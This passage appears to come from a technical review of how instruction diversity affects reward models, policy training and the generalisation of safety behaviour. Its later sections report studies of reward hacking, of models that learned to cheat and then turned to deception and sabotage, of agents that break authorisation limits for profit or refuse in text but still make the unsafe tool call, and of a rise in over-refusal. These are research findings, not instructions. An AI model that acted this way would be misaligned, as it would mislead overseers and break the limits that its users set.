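| First | 1: brief note | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| First | 2: warm email | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Second | 1: brief note | 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Second | 2: warm email | 0.9 | 2.0 | −1.1 |

The effect of the instruction on the preference is

$$\Delta=\big[r(x_1,A)-r(x_1,B)\big]-\big[r(x_2,A)-r(x_2,B)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two instructions. Effects that depend only on the instruction or only on the response cancel in $\Delta$, which is 1.6 for the first model and 0 for the second. The second model reacts to the instruction, since its scores are higher under instruction 2, but it scores the longer draft higher under both instructions.

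Both instructions should be the same type. If one asked for an email and the other for a report, a model that always prefers short emails and long reports could pass without using the details of either request.

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use swapped instructions for training as well as testing. They start with a response that breaks part of an instruction, for example by using three bullet points instead of two, and have a model write another instruction that the response would satisfy. They then train on the same pair of responses under both instructions, with the preference reversed for the second. The full set had 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. On new response pairs, accuracy under the second instruction rose from 6.8% to 62.3%, and accuracy under the original one did not fall. The experiment measured the reward implied by a DPO-trained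 model, so a separate reward model might respond differently.

A developer can find out whether the weakness is limited to unfamiliar requests by leaving some types of instruction, such as contracts, out of training and running the swap test on both familiar and unfamiliar types. The pairs for both should be equally easy for people to judge, because a difference in difficulty could look like a failure to generalise. If the reward model does well on a familiar type, such as emails, but badly on contracts, it probably needs more contract instructions. If it does badly on both, the developer should first check whether the existing labels reward the right things, and add pairs in which a change to the instruction reverses the preference.

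## Choosing instructions for policy training

Adding instructions reliably improved Hou and colleagues' reward models. For the policy, an instruction's value depends on how often the policy already succeeds at it. Instructions that the policy always or never gets right can use computation without improving it.

### When an instruction teaches the policy something

Many developers now train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each instruction, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

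$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the instruction is "Decline the meeting in under 60 words", and a program gives a reward of 1 to drafts within the limit and 0 to the rest. If one of eight drafts is short enough, it gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are short enough, or all eight are too long, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. Apart from any KL penalty, the policy then learns nothing from the group.

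If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every response succeeds and that every response fails.

| Success rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
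| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Larger groups of responses make very easy and very hard instructions more useful, but generating 64 responses takes eight times as much compute as generating eight. In Hou and colleagues' policy experiments, the largest improvements usually came from raising the number of responses from one to four. Going from eight to 16 added less, and on AlignBench, 16 responses made the policy significantly worse.

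The formula assumes rewards of 0 or 1. A reward model rarely gives two drafts the same score, so almost every group has some variation in its scores. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so drafts scoring between 1.19 and 1.21 can change the policy as much as drafts scoring between 0.2 and 2.2. With open-ended requests like the meeting email, the greater risk is that the policy learns from meaningless differences in score.

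A policy's average success rate doesn't show how much it can learn from an instruction set. A policy that succeeds half the time on every instruction will have mixed results, with both successes and failures, in 99% of groups of eight responses, while one that always succeeds on half the instructions and always fails on the rest will have none. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, investigated whether supervised fine-tuning affects how often results are mixed. They trained Olmo 3 7B on worked solutions that used either varied or similar reasoning, then sampled eight responses to each of 64 maths instructions. The model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of the instructions and the other on 46.9%, a difference of only five instructions.

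They also varied both the instructions and the responses in the same experiment, keeping the number of fine-tuning examples fixed. After reinforcement learning, they measured the share of unfamiliar puzzles that Qwen3-4B-Base could solve within 64 attempts. Using solutions from twelve models instead of one raised this share by about 18 percentage points. Increasing the number of puzzle types in the fine-tuning set from 16 to 399 raised it by at most 6.4 points, and by less than half a point when twelve models had written the solutions.

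Response diversity therefore mattered more than instruction diversity here, the reverse of what Hou and colleagues found for reward models. But all the fine-tuning instructions were puzzles, so we can't tell from this result what adding emails or contracts would do.

### Selecting instructions by predicted success

Dynamic Sampling is one way to avoid wasted groups. The policy responds to more instructions than a batch needs, and a program discards every group of responses whose rewards are all the same. If rewards differ in only half the groups, the policy has to generate twice as many responses as the batch uses.

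Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, reduce this cost by predicting success before the policy responds. Their method, GPS, repeats four steps:

1. A small model predicts the policy's success rate on every instruction in the pool, using the instruction's embedding and the results of earlier batches.
2. A program builds a batch one instruction at a time, favouring intermediate success rates and adding a diversity term that takes earlier batches into account.
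3. The policy responds to the batch, and a program checks the answers and updates the policy.
4. The new results update the small model.

MoPPS, an earlier method, keeps a separate estimate for each instruction. If an instruction was last used 500 steps ago, its estimate is probably out of date. GPS can adjust it using recent results on other instructions. Qu and colleagues prove that using this extra information can't make an ideal predictor less accurate, though a real one could still confuse two similarly worded problems of different difficulty.

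GPS reportedly made training up to twice as fast as random selection. It also matched or beat methods that test instructions by generating responses to them, while using up to 69% less compute for generation. Both figures are best cases from maths and logic problems with checkable answers.

### How selection can narrow the set

Selecting instructions by success rate also changes the mix of instructions. Suppose a set has four kinds of instructions, the policy has the same success rate on every instruction within a kind, and each instruction gets eight responses.

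| Kind | Share of the set | Success rate | Chance of mixed rewards | Share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 40% | 50% | 99% | 72% |
| Length limits | 40% | 95% | 34% | 24% |
| Logic puzzles | 10% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Data formats | 10% | 99% | 8% | 1% |

The last column applies even to random sampling, because the policy learns only from mixed groups. Dynamic Sampling keeps the same proportions but fills the whole batch with mixed groups. A rule that always picks the problems with success rates closest to 50% would change the proportions much more, because it would choose only maths problems.

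Leaving out the data formats may do little harm at first, because the policy already handles them well. But the policy could lose that skill during training, and a selector that relies on old results won't detect the loss. Leaving out logic puzzles is worse, because the policy needs to improve at them.

Developers can select instructions separately within each kind and reserve part of every batch for instructions chosen at random. GPS's diversity term should also help, but it doesn't guarantee each kind a minimum share.

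For instructions that are too hard, developers can add easier versions. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) do this for requests with up to five constraints. If the policy satisfies each constraint half the time, independently, it satisfies all five in only 3% of responses. If the reward required all five, 22% of groups of eight responses would contain both successes and failures, compared with 99% for a single constraint. Ren and colleagues therefore also train on versions with only the first constraint, the first two, and so on. They also give partial credit by averaging the scores for the separate constraints.

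Removing the easier versions lowered the IFEval score of a 7B reasoning model by 4.0 points and its scores on four other benchmarks by 1.9 to 3.6. But the easier versions add no new tasks. The constraint-following part of the set has about 13,600 instructions made from only about 2,800 requests.

### Why more instructions stopped helping

Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 instructions for policy training and tested the policy during training. On most reasoning tasks, including competition maths and coding, scores rose quickly and then barely improved, even though the reward kept increasing. The researchers suspect that inaccurate reward models limit the gains. They didn't compare broad instruction sets with narrow ones, so we can't conclude that a narrower set would have done as well.

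In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a larger instruction set at ByteDance. They added five million instructions to an original one million (six million new ones, according to one caption). Their smaller policy, with about 25B parameters, scored 37.7 overall with either set. With the larger set, performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

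For most of these instructions, a reward model compared the policy's response with a reference, and a score of 0.5 meant they were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new instructions scored above 0.5, but many of the high-scoring responses were worse than the references. This is reward hacking, in which the policy finds patterns that raise the reward without improving the response. It was most frequent and severe at the highest scores.

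The Pre-PPO method normalises rewards within each subject area, then selects the 10% of new instructions with the lowest rewards and adds them to the original set. The researchers also trained on coding and maths before introducing other requests, since those answers are easier to check.

Together, the two changes raised the smaller model's score from 37.7 to 38.8. On a harder test set, they raised a 150B model's score from 34.0 to 35.4, and Pre-PPO alone accounted for 1.1 points of that gain. In human evaluations of the larger model, the overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

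Keeping 20% or 50% of the new instructions worked noticeably worse than keeping 10%. These comparisons change both the number of instructions and their typical reward, so they don't show how much each mattered. They are also weak evidence against diversity, because most of the new instructions concerned maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing, which the original set already covered.

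Pre-PPO favours some of the low-reward instructions that RIP would discard as unclear, so developers should remove or repair unanswerable requests before using it.

Selecting instructions by low reward also seems to work better for some tasks than for others. Restoring maths and logic instructions that Pre-PPO had excluded slightly improved performance. Shen and colleagues infer that, among the excluded instructions, the harm came from creative writing and role-play requests whose responses differed in obvious ways. Removing those requests protects the policy from a weak reward model but also gives it less training in writing. Improving the reward model would avoid that trade-off.

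### Writing new instructions as the policy improves

A fixed instruction set gets less useful during training because the policy eventually succeeds almost every time on many of the instructions. Developers can replace these with new ones.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combines new instructions with a policy that judges its own responses. Each round has four steps:

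1. A model writes new instructions from examples, much as in Self-Instruct.
2. The policy writes several responses to each one.
3. The policy scores those responses using written criteria.
4. DPO trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B and reported a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after each round. The improvements were smaller on maths, coding and reasoning than on tasks such as writing, and the responses kept getting longer. In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model wrote the instructions, so the results are better evidence of the policy's ability to judge responses than of its ability to write useful instructions.

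In Ren and colleagues' tests, the Self-Rewarding baseline raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by 1.3 points on IFEval, 1.0 on CFBench and 0.3 on FollowBench, while their own method raised them by 5.0, 5.0 and 2.4. CFBench and FollowBench include constraints that a program can't check. Their method also trains without human labels, but GPT-4o added the constraints to the instructions it trains on. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the two methods also calculate rewards differently.

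*Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's results to decide which instructions to develop further. The method, eva, alternates between a "creator" and a "solver", which is the policy. The solver writes several responses to each instruction, and a reward model scores them. The creator favours instructions with a large gap between the best and worst scores and rewrites them with operations like those in Evol-Instruct. The solver then trains on the new instructions. Ye and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B achieves higher win rates on Arena-Hard with eva than when trained on the starting instructions alone.

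For open-ended requests, a large reward gap plays a similar role to mixed rewards. But RIP discards instructions with large gaps because they may be ambiguous, so a method like eva, which generates variations on large-gap instructions, could produce many versions of a confusing request.

Both methods can narrow the instruction set over time, because the instructions from one round become examples for the next and small biases accumulate. Suppose a set is half emails and half planning tasks, and each round multiplies the ratio of emails to planning tasks by 1.2. After ten rounds, emails make up 86% of the set. If half of every round's instructions came from the original set, the share of emails would level off at about 54%.

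Letting the policy write the instructions could make this worse, since post-training often makes a model's output less varied. If the policy also judges the responses, it may miss its own mistakes. For example, it might misinterpret a request about a lease, give its response a high score, and then write no more instructions about leases. Developers can reduce these risks by including human-written instructions in every round, checking the share of each kind of instruction, and using a judge that doesn't change with the policy.

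### Training on varied constraints

Precise constraints are convenient for testing how instruction variety affects a policy because a program can check whether a response meets them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that most models overfit to the 25 constraint types in IFEval. Their benchmark, IFBench, combines 58 new constraint types with unreleased WildChat requests to make 300 test instructions. They also wrote another 29 constraint types for training.

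The training instructions combine requests from Tülu 3's supervised set with constraints from IFEval and from a separate set of constraint types made for training. A version of Tülu 3 8B that had already gone through DPO was then trained on these instructions with GRPO. One version of the training also used a general reward model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
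| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After constraint training with a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The large gain on IFBench shows that the training carried over to new constraint types. Other experiments looked at which kinds of variety helped:

- **More constraints per instruction:** Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's instructions have at most three and IFBench's at most two.
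- **Wider ranges:** Models did worse when the numbers in the training constraints never overlapped with those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing. A range that included the test values and extended beyond them worked as well as the test range itself, and often better.
- **More categories:** Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval performance most. Leaving out constraints on capitalization or format made little difference.

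The evidence for adding more types is weaker. Pyatkin and colleagues kept their 29 training types and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number of added types had less effect on IFBench scores. They nevertheless conclude that a larger and more varied set helps models generalise.

The training method also affects which instructions the policy can learn from. Each DPO pair needed at least one response that satisfied every constraint. Among the instructions that models answered fully correctly, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five, which left few of the hardest instructions for DPO. With the same starting model and instructions, GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67. On IFBench, they differed by only 1.3 points.

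Constraint training also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points, because the policy put the constraints ahead of the request. In one example, a maths problem about a flower shop also required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

The combined reward in the table's last row was meant to prevent this. When a response earned some reward for meeting its constraints, it got an extra point if the reward model's score was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three quarters of the IFBench gain.

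### Precise rewards or more kinds of constraint

Many constraints, such as a polite tone, need a judge to check them instead of a program. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, tested whether adding such constraints to a training set helps. They started with 22,000 instructions, of which 22.3% had constraints that a program could check and the rest had constraints that a language model judged. They trained four models on each part and on the full mixture. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

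| Model | Before training | Rule-checked | Judge-scored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Zeng and colleagues state that training on rule-checked constraints alone consistently beat the mixture, but the mixture was slightly ahead on average for two of the four models. Three of the five benchmarks contain only rule-checked constraints, so the average favours that kind of training. On CFBench, the mixture was ahead for two models and tied for the others. The rule-checked set's main advantage is that it performed about as well with less than a quarter of the instructions.

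Constraint types are only one kind of instruction diversity. Adding a word limit or asking for a friendly tone doesn't change the task or subject of a request for a soup recipe. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Pyatkin and colleagues systematically varied the range of tasks and subjects, so their results don't show how broad that range should be.

The strongest part of Zeng and colleagues' argument is about the judge's errors. When Qwen3-32B checked all of an instruction's judge-scored constraints together, it caught only 20.9% of the responses that human experts had marked as violations. Suppose all eight responses in an instruction's group violate a constraint, and the judge misses each violation independently with a probability of 79.1%. The group then has about an 85% chance of getting mixed rewards, and every difference between those rewards is a judge error. Selecting for mixed rewards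 would therefore favour this instruction.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the effect of errors directly by randomly marking responses to rule-checked instructions as correct. Performance held up when they did this 10% of the time but declined at higher rates. Their test of diversity is less convincing because it varied the number of constraints per instruction, not the number of constraint types. Unlike Pyatkin and colleagues, they found no consistent benefit from adding more constraints.

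Zeng and colleagues' best training set still includes both rule-checked and judge-scored constraints. They removed instructions that never earned a reward in a short trial run and allowed at most one judge-scored constraint per instruction. These two steps raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score to 64.8, 7.5 points above its score with the original mixture. The first step presumably removes some difficult instructions along with the impossible ones. Zeng and colleagues say that more diversity helps if the rewards are precise.

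*VerIF* (2025) combines rule checks with a judge, and its results support keeping judge-scored constraints. Removing the judge lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7 and CFBench from 72.0 to 59.0. Removing the rule checks lowered IFEval to 76.2 but raised CFBench slightly, to 73.0. The judge was QwQ-32B, which caught 33.1% of violations in Zeng and colleagues' test, more than Qwen3-32B did. Replacing it with Qwen2.5-72B reduced the IFEval score to 76.9.

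Before adding judge-scored instructions, a developer can have people label a few hundred of the policy's responses and count how many violations the judge misses. Asking the judge about one constraint at a time may be enough to make it usable. This raised the share of violations that Qwen3-32B caught from 20.9% to 54.7%.

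## Testing behaviour on instructions unlike the training set

Pyatkin and colleagues showed that training on some types of constraint carries over to others, but new constraints are only one way for an instruction to be unfamiliar. A developer can test a policy in four steps, each further from the training set than the last. The table is for a policy trained on the meeting email and many other office requests, all in ordinary chat.

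| Step | Example of a test instruction | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Can you let Priya know I'll miss Thursday's budget meeting?" | Every version of this request |
| New task in a known domain | Write an agenda for a budget meeting | All requests for agendas |
| New domain | Explain the repairs clause in a lease | Everything about contracts |
| New setting | Use an email tool to find the clash and send the reply | Everything with tools |

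Later steps aren't always harder, because an instruction can resemble the training set in most ways and differ in the one that matters. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network trained on forks with three to five tines and tested on one with six. Similarly, a request to email a colleague's salary to a client looks like other office email requests, but it may be the only one that raises a question of permission.

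*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes such a test, in which tasks limit what an agent is authorised to do. In scenarios with new names, documents and tools, models trained only to do the task did more authorised work but also broke the limits for profit more often. Safety training reduced these violations on 24 new tasks, even when each account had its own limit instead of the single overall limit used in training. When the limits were looser, the safety-trained model used the extra permission, so it hadn't simply learned to do less.

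### Holding out whole groups

Suppose every request in an instruction set appears in five wordings, and the developer holds out 10% of the instructions at random. Only about 0.01% of test instructions will have all four of their other wordings in the test set too, so nearly every test instruction will have a paraphrase in training. If the policy handles 90% of requests that appear in training in another wording but only 60% of new ones, a random split will give a score of about 90%, while holding out all five wordings of each test request will give 60%.

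A developer can also hold out whole groups of users, as InstructGPT did by splitting its data by customer, or whole kinds of request, as the string-rewriting experiments did by testing models on new rules. To hold out a topic such as contracts, a developer has to remove it from the supervised examples, the preference pairs, the policy's training instructions and the seeds used to generate new instructions. Rewritten instructions should stay on the same side of the split as their originals. The model will still have read about contracts in pretraining, so the test only measures whether trained behaviour carries over to them.

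A low score on contracts might only mean that contracts are difficult. To find out, the developer can train one model with contract instructions and another with the same number of other instructions in their place. If $s_0$ is the starting model's score on contracts, $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score after training with them and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score after training without them, the share of the improvement that carries over is

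$$T=\frac{s_{\text{out}}-s_0}{s_{\text{in}}-s_0}$$

With scores of 40, 70 and 55 respectively, half of the improvement carries over. The developer should repeat the test with several kinds of request, because even a thousand questions about contracts cover only one new domain.

### Consistency across similar instructions

Even small changes to an instruction cause failures, and average accuracy can hide them. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, a study presented at the ACL conference in 2026, test models on "cousin prompts", which have similar aims but differ in small ways. For a group of $k$ cousins,

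$$\text{reliable@}k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if all } k \text{ responses pass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A model's score is the average over all groups. The next table lists five requests, each with four cousins, and shows how many of those cousins each of two hypothetical models gets right.

| Request | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Decline a meeting in under 60 words | 4 | 3 |
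| Summarise a lease in three bullet points | 4 | 3 |
| Return a recipe in a set data format | 4 | 3 |
| Plan a week of meals without using commas | 4 | 3 |
| Write a poem without the letter "e" | 0 | 4 |
| **Average accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **reliable@4** | **80%** | **20%** |

The two models have the same accuracy but need different training instructions. The first can't reliably write without certain letters, so the developer should add requests that exclude them. The second has every skill but often fails when a request changes slightly, so it probably needs more varied versions of familiar requests.

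Dong and colleagues built the IFEval++ benchmark from the 541 instructions in IFEval. For each instruction, they added nine variants: three with new wording, three with an extra demand that doesn't conflict with the original, and three with a changed constraint or task. For example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words".

| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
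| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 |

Gemma ranked 17th of 26 open models on accuracy but 7th on reliable@10, so the second measure adds information. But the drop from accuracy to reliable@10 exaggerates the effect of changing the instructions. A model that passed each instruction independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten in only 66% of groups, even if the cousins were no harder than the originals. GPT-5 does better than that because its failures cluster on the same requests. Its reliable@4 score was 90.4 when the cousins only had new wording and 86.5 when they had extra demands, which suggests that rewording is easier to handle.

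RMGAP's consistency measure applies a similar idea to reward models.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets. Training on Alpaca, a broad set largely unrelated to the test, slightly lowered reliability. Training on new variants of the IFEval instructions steadily raised it, to above 45%. But the researchers removed only exact copies of the test instructions, so the training set still contained close variants of them. The improvement therefore shows that training on instructions similar to those in the test helps. The Alpaca result gives no evidence that general breadth helps.

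### From chat to tool use

The most important evidence on new settings comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to get rewards by cheating, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained, including deception, cooperation with malicious users and attempts at sabotage.

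The researchers then gave the model standard RLHF safety training with chat-style instructions. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over several steps. A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was fixed.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies: making the safety training more diverse, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The third stopped the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat. The success of more diverse safety training is good evidence that chat instructions alone were too narrow. It is weaker evidence that breadth helps in general, because adding agentic scenarios would also make the training more like the tests that the model had failed.

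*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes generalising to new situations from generalising to new scaffolds, the software that connects a model to tools. A test can isolate the scaffold's effect by keeping the request the same. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) does this by giving a model identical prompts and policies with and without tools, though only for transferring funds.

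*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares text refusals with tool calls on 2,304 prompts. Models sometimes refused an unsafe request in text but still made the tool call. At worst, a model did this for 66% of the requests it had refused in text. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar problem when models control robots, though its samples were small and it used only one wording per task.

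Training a model on refusals in text can also lead it to refuse when using tools, but not dependably. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small trial that used no tool calls in training. Refusals carried over to tool use in three of the model and training combinations, while the results for others were inconclusive. Each model had only one training run.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise than the ability to do a task. Suppose the right behaviour changes by at most $L$ for each unit of difference between two tasks. An agent that reuses what it learned on the nearest training task, at distance $d$, is wrong by at most $Ld$. If $L$ is three times as large for safe behaviour as for task ability, the training tasks have to be three times as close together to give the same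 guarantee. When tasks vary in two dimensions, this requires about nine times as many training tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of control problems, $L$ is often larger when there are safety requirements. They also trained a Llama 3.2 model to imitate either a safe or an unsafe agent on customer-management tasks. The model imitated each about equally well on the training tasks but had considerably more trouble imitating the safe agent on new ones. The proof doesn't cover language models, but the experiment suggests that developers shouldn't assume safety will generalise as far as skill does.

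### What more varied safety training changed

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of varied safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chat without tools. The researchers think this is largely why Claude misbehaved in agentic tests.

The researchers started from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared several mixes of reinforcement learning tasks. The basic mix covered many topics, but most tasks had a harmful request and little or no system prompt. In the varied version, they left the user's request unchanged but added more complex system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the request.

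Adding the varied tasks led to a small but significant increase in how fast the model improved on tests that tempt it to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that the change "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but its results support only the more modest claim. The experiment shows that the context around a request matters as well as its topic. But it changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we can't tell which helped. The tool definitions also made training look a little more like the tests.

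### Breadth or similarity to the test

Kutasov and colleagues also compared two kinds of training data: scenarios much like the tests, and ordinary chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. In the tests, the model itself faces a dilemma and has to act. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
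|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Same, with more data | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Matching the test setting was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. The advice data also gave the best overall result on a separate, automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered misbehaviour scores on those tests but not on held-out measures, which is a good reason to keep at least one test unlike any of the training data.

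But these results don't show that instruction breadth was responsible. The second and third rows use similar instructions, and the better responses account for most of the improvement. Leaving out the step that rewrote the responses in the advice data raised misbehaviour to 19%, while leaving out the step that improved the instructions raised it to only 2%, which was within the margin of error.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) found a similarly large improvement in agentic behaviour after training only on single-turn chats. Qwen 3.6-27B wrote its own ethical dilemmas from 935 starting scenarios, then judged its own responses. Supervised training on this data cut its average rate of misbehaviour in one set of agentic tests from 79.1% to 3.8%. Anthropic reports that the effects of training on simple conversations can also carry over to agentic tasks if the model first trains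 on documents about its intended behaviour.

The SIGMA researchers also varied the number of times they generated a pair of tasks from each scenario.

| Task pairs attempted per scenario | Misbehaviour in agentic tests | Score for carrying out harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.1 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 14.8 |

Most of the benefit came from the first one or two pairs. Since the scenarios stayed the same, this is evidence that variations on a scenario soon stop helping, but it doesn't show how many scenarios a developer needs.

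*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a test with whole domains held out. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as accepting correction and planning for possible harms. They compared this model with one trained for the same amount on ordinary data alone. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests unlike the added data and significantly lower on three, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. It also refused more often, including in everyday chats, where refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Most of the gains remained when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

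When the researchers left health and science out of the added conversations, the model still improved on health tests. When they used only health conversations, it improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points across the 19. Good behaviour can therefore spread from one domain to many others, which weakens the case that training has to cover every domain. The averages of 9.1 and 11.3 come from different sets of tests, so comparing them doesn't show that narrow training works better.

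In the same experiments, adding the instructions had no measurable effect without a reward for the right behaviour. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven.

In other experiments, the effect faded with distance from the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave either well or badly. The two sets of documents produced clearly different answers to multiple-choice questions close to the training data. After reasoning training, the difference mostly disappeared in chat tests, and agentic tests showed no significant difference on average. The experiment used documents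 rather than instructions, but a developer who used only the multiple-choice questions would have overestimated how far the effect generalised. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) also reports mixed effects from more diverse safety data, though for models that detect misbehaviour.

None of these experiments varies the training set's breadth independently of its similarity to the test. A developer could do this with four training sets of the same size, using the same reward and tests with new tools in new domains. The rates of misbehaviour below are invented.

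| Training domains | Chat only | Half chat, half tool use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 14% |
| 40 | 26% | 8% |

Here, increasing the domains from four to 40 lowers misbehaviour by 4 points in chat-only training and by 6 when training includes tools. Adding tool use lowers it by 16 points with four domains and by 18 with 40. A developer who compared only the narrow chat set with the broad mixed one would see a 22-point drop and might credit all of it to diversity, although most of it came from training in the same setting as the test.
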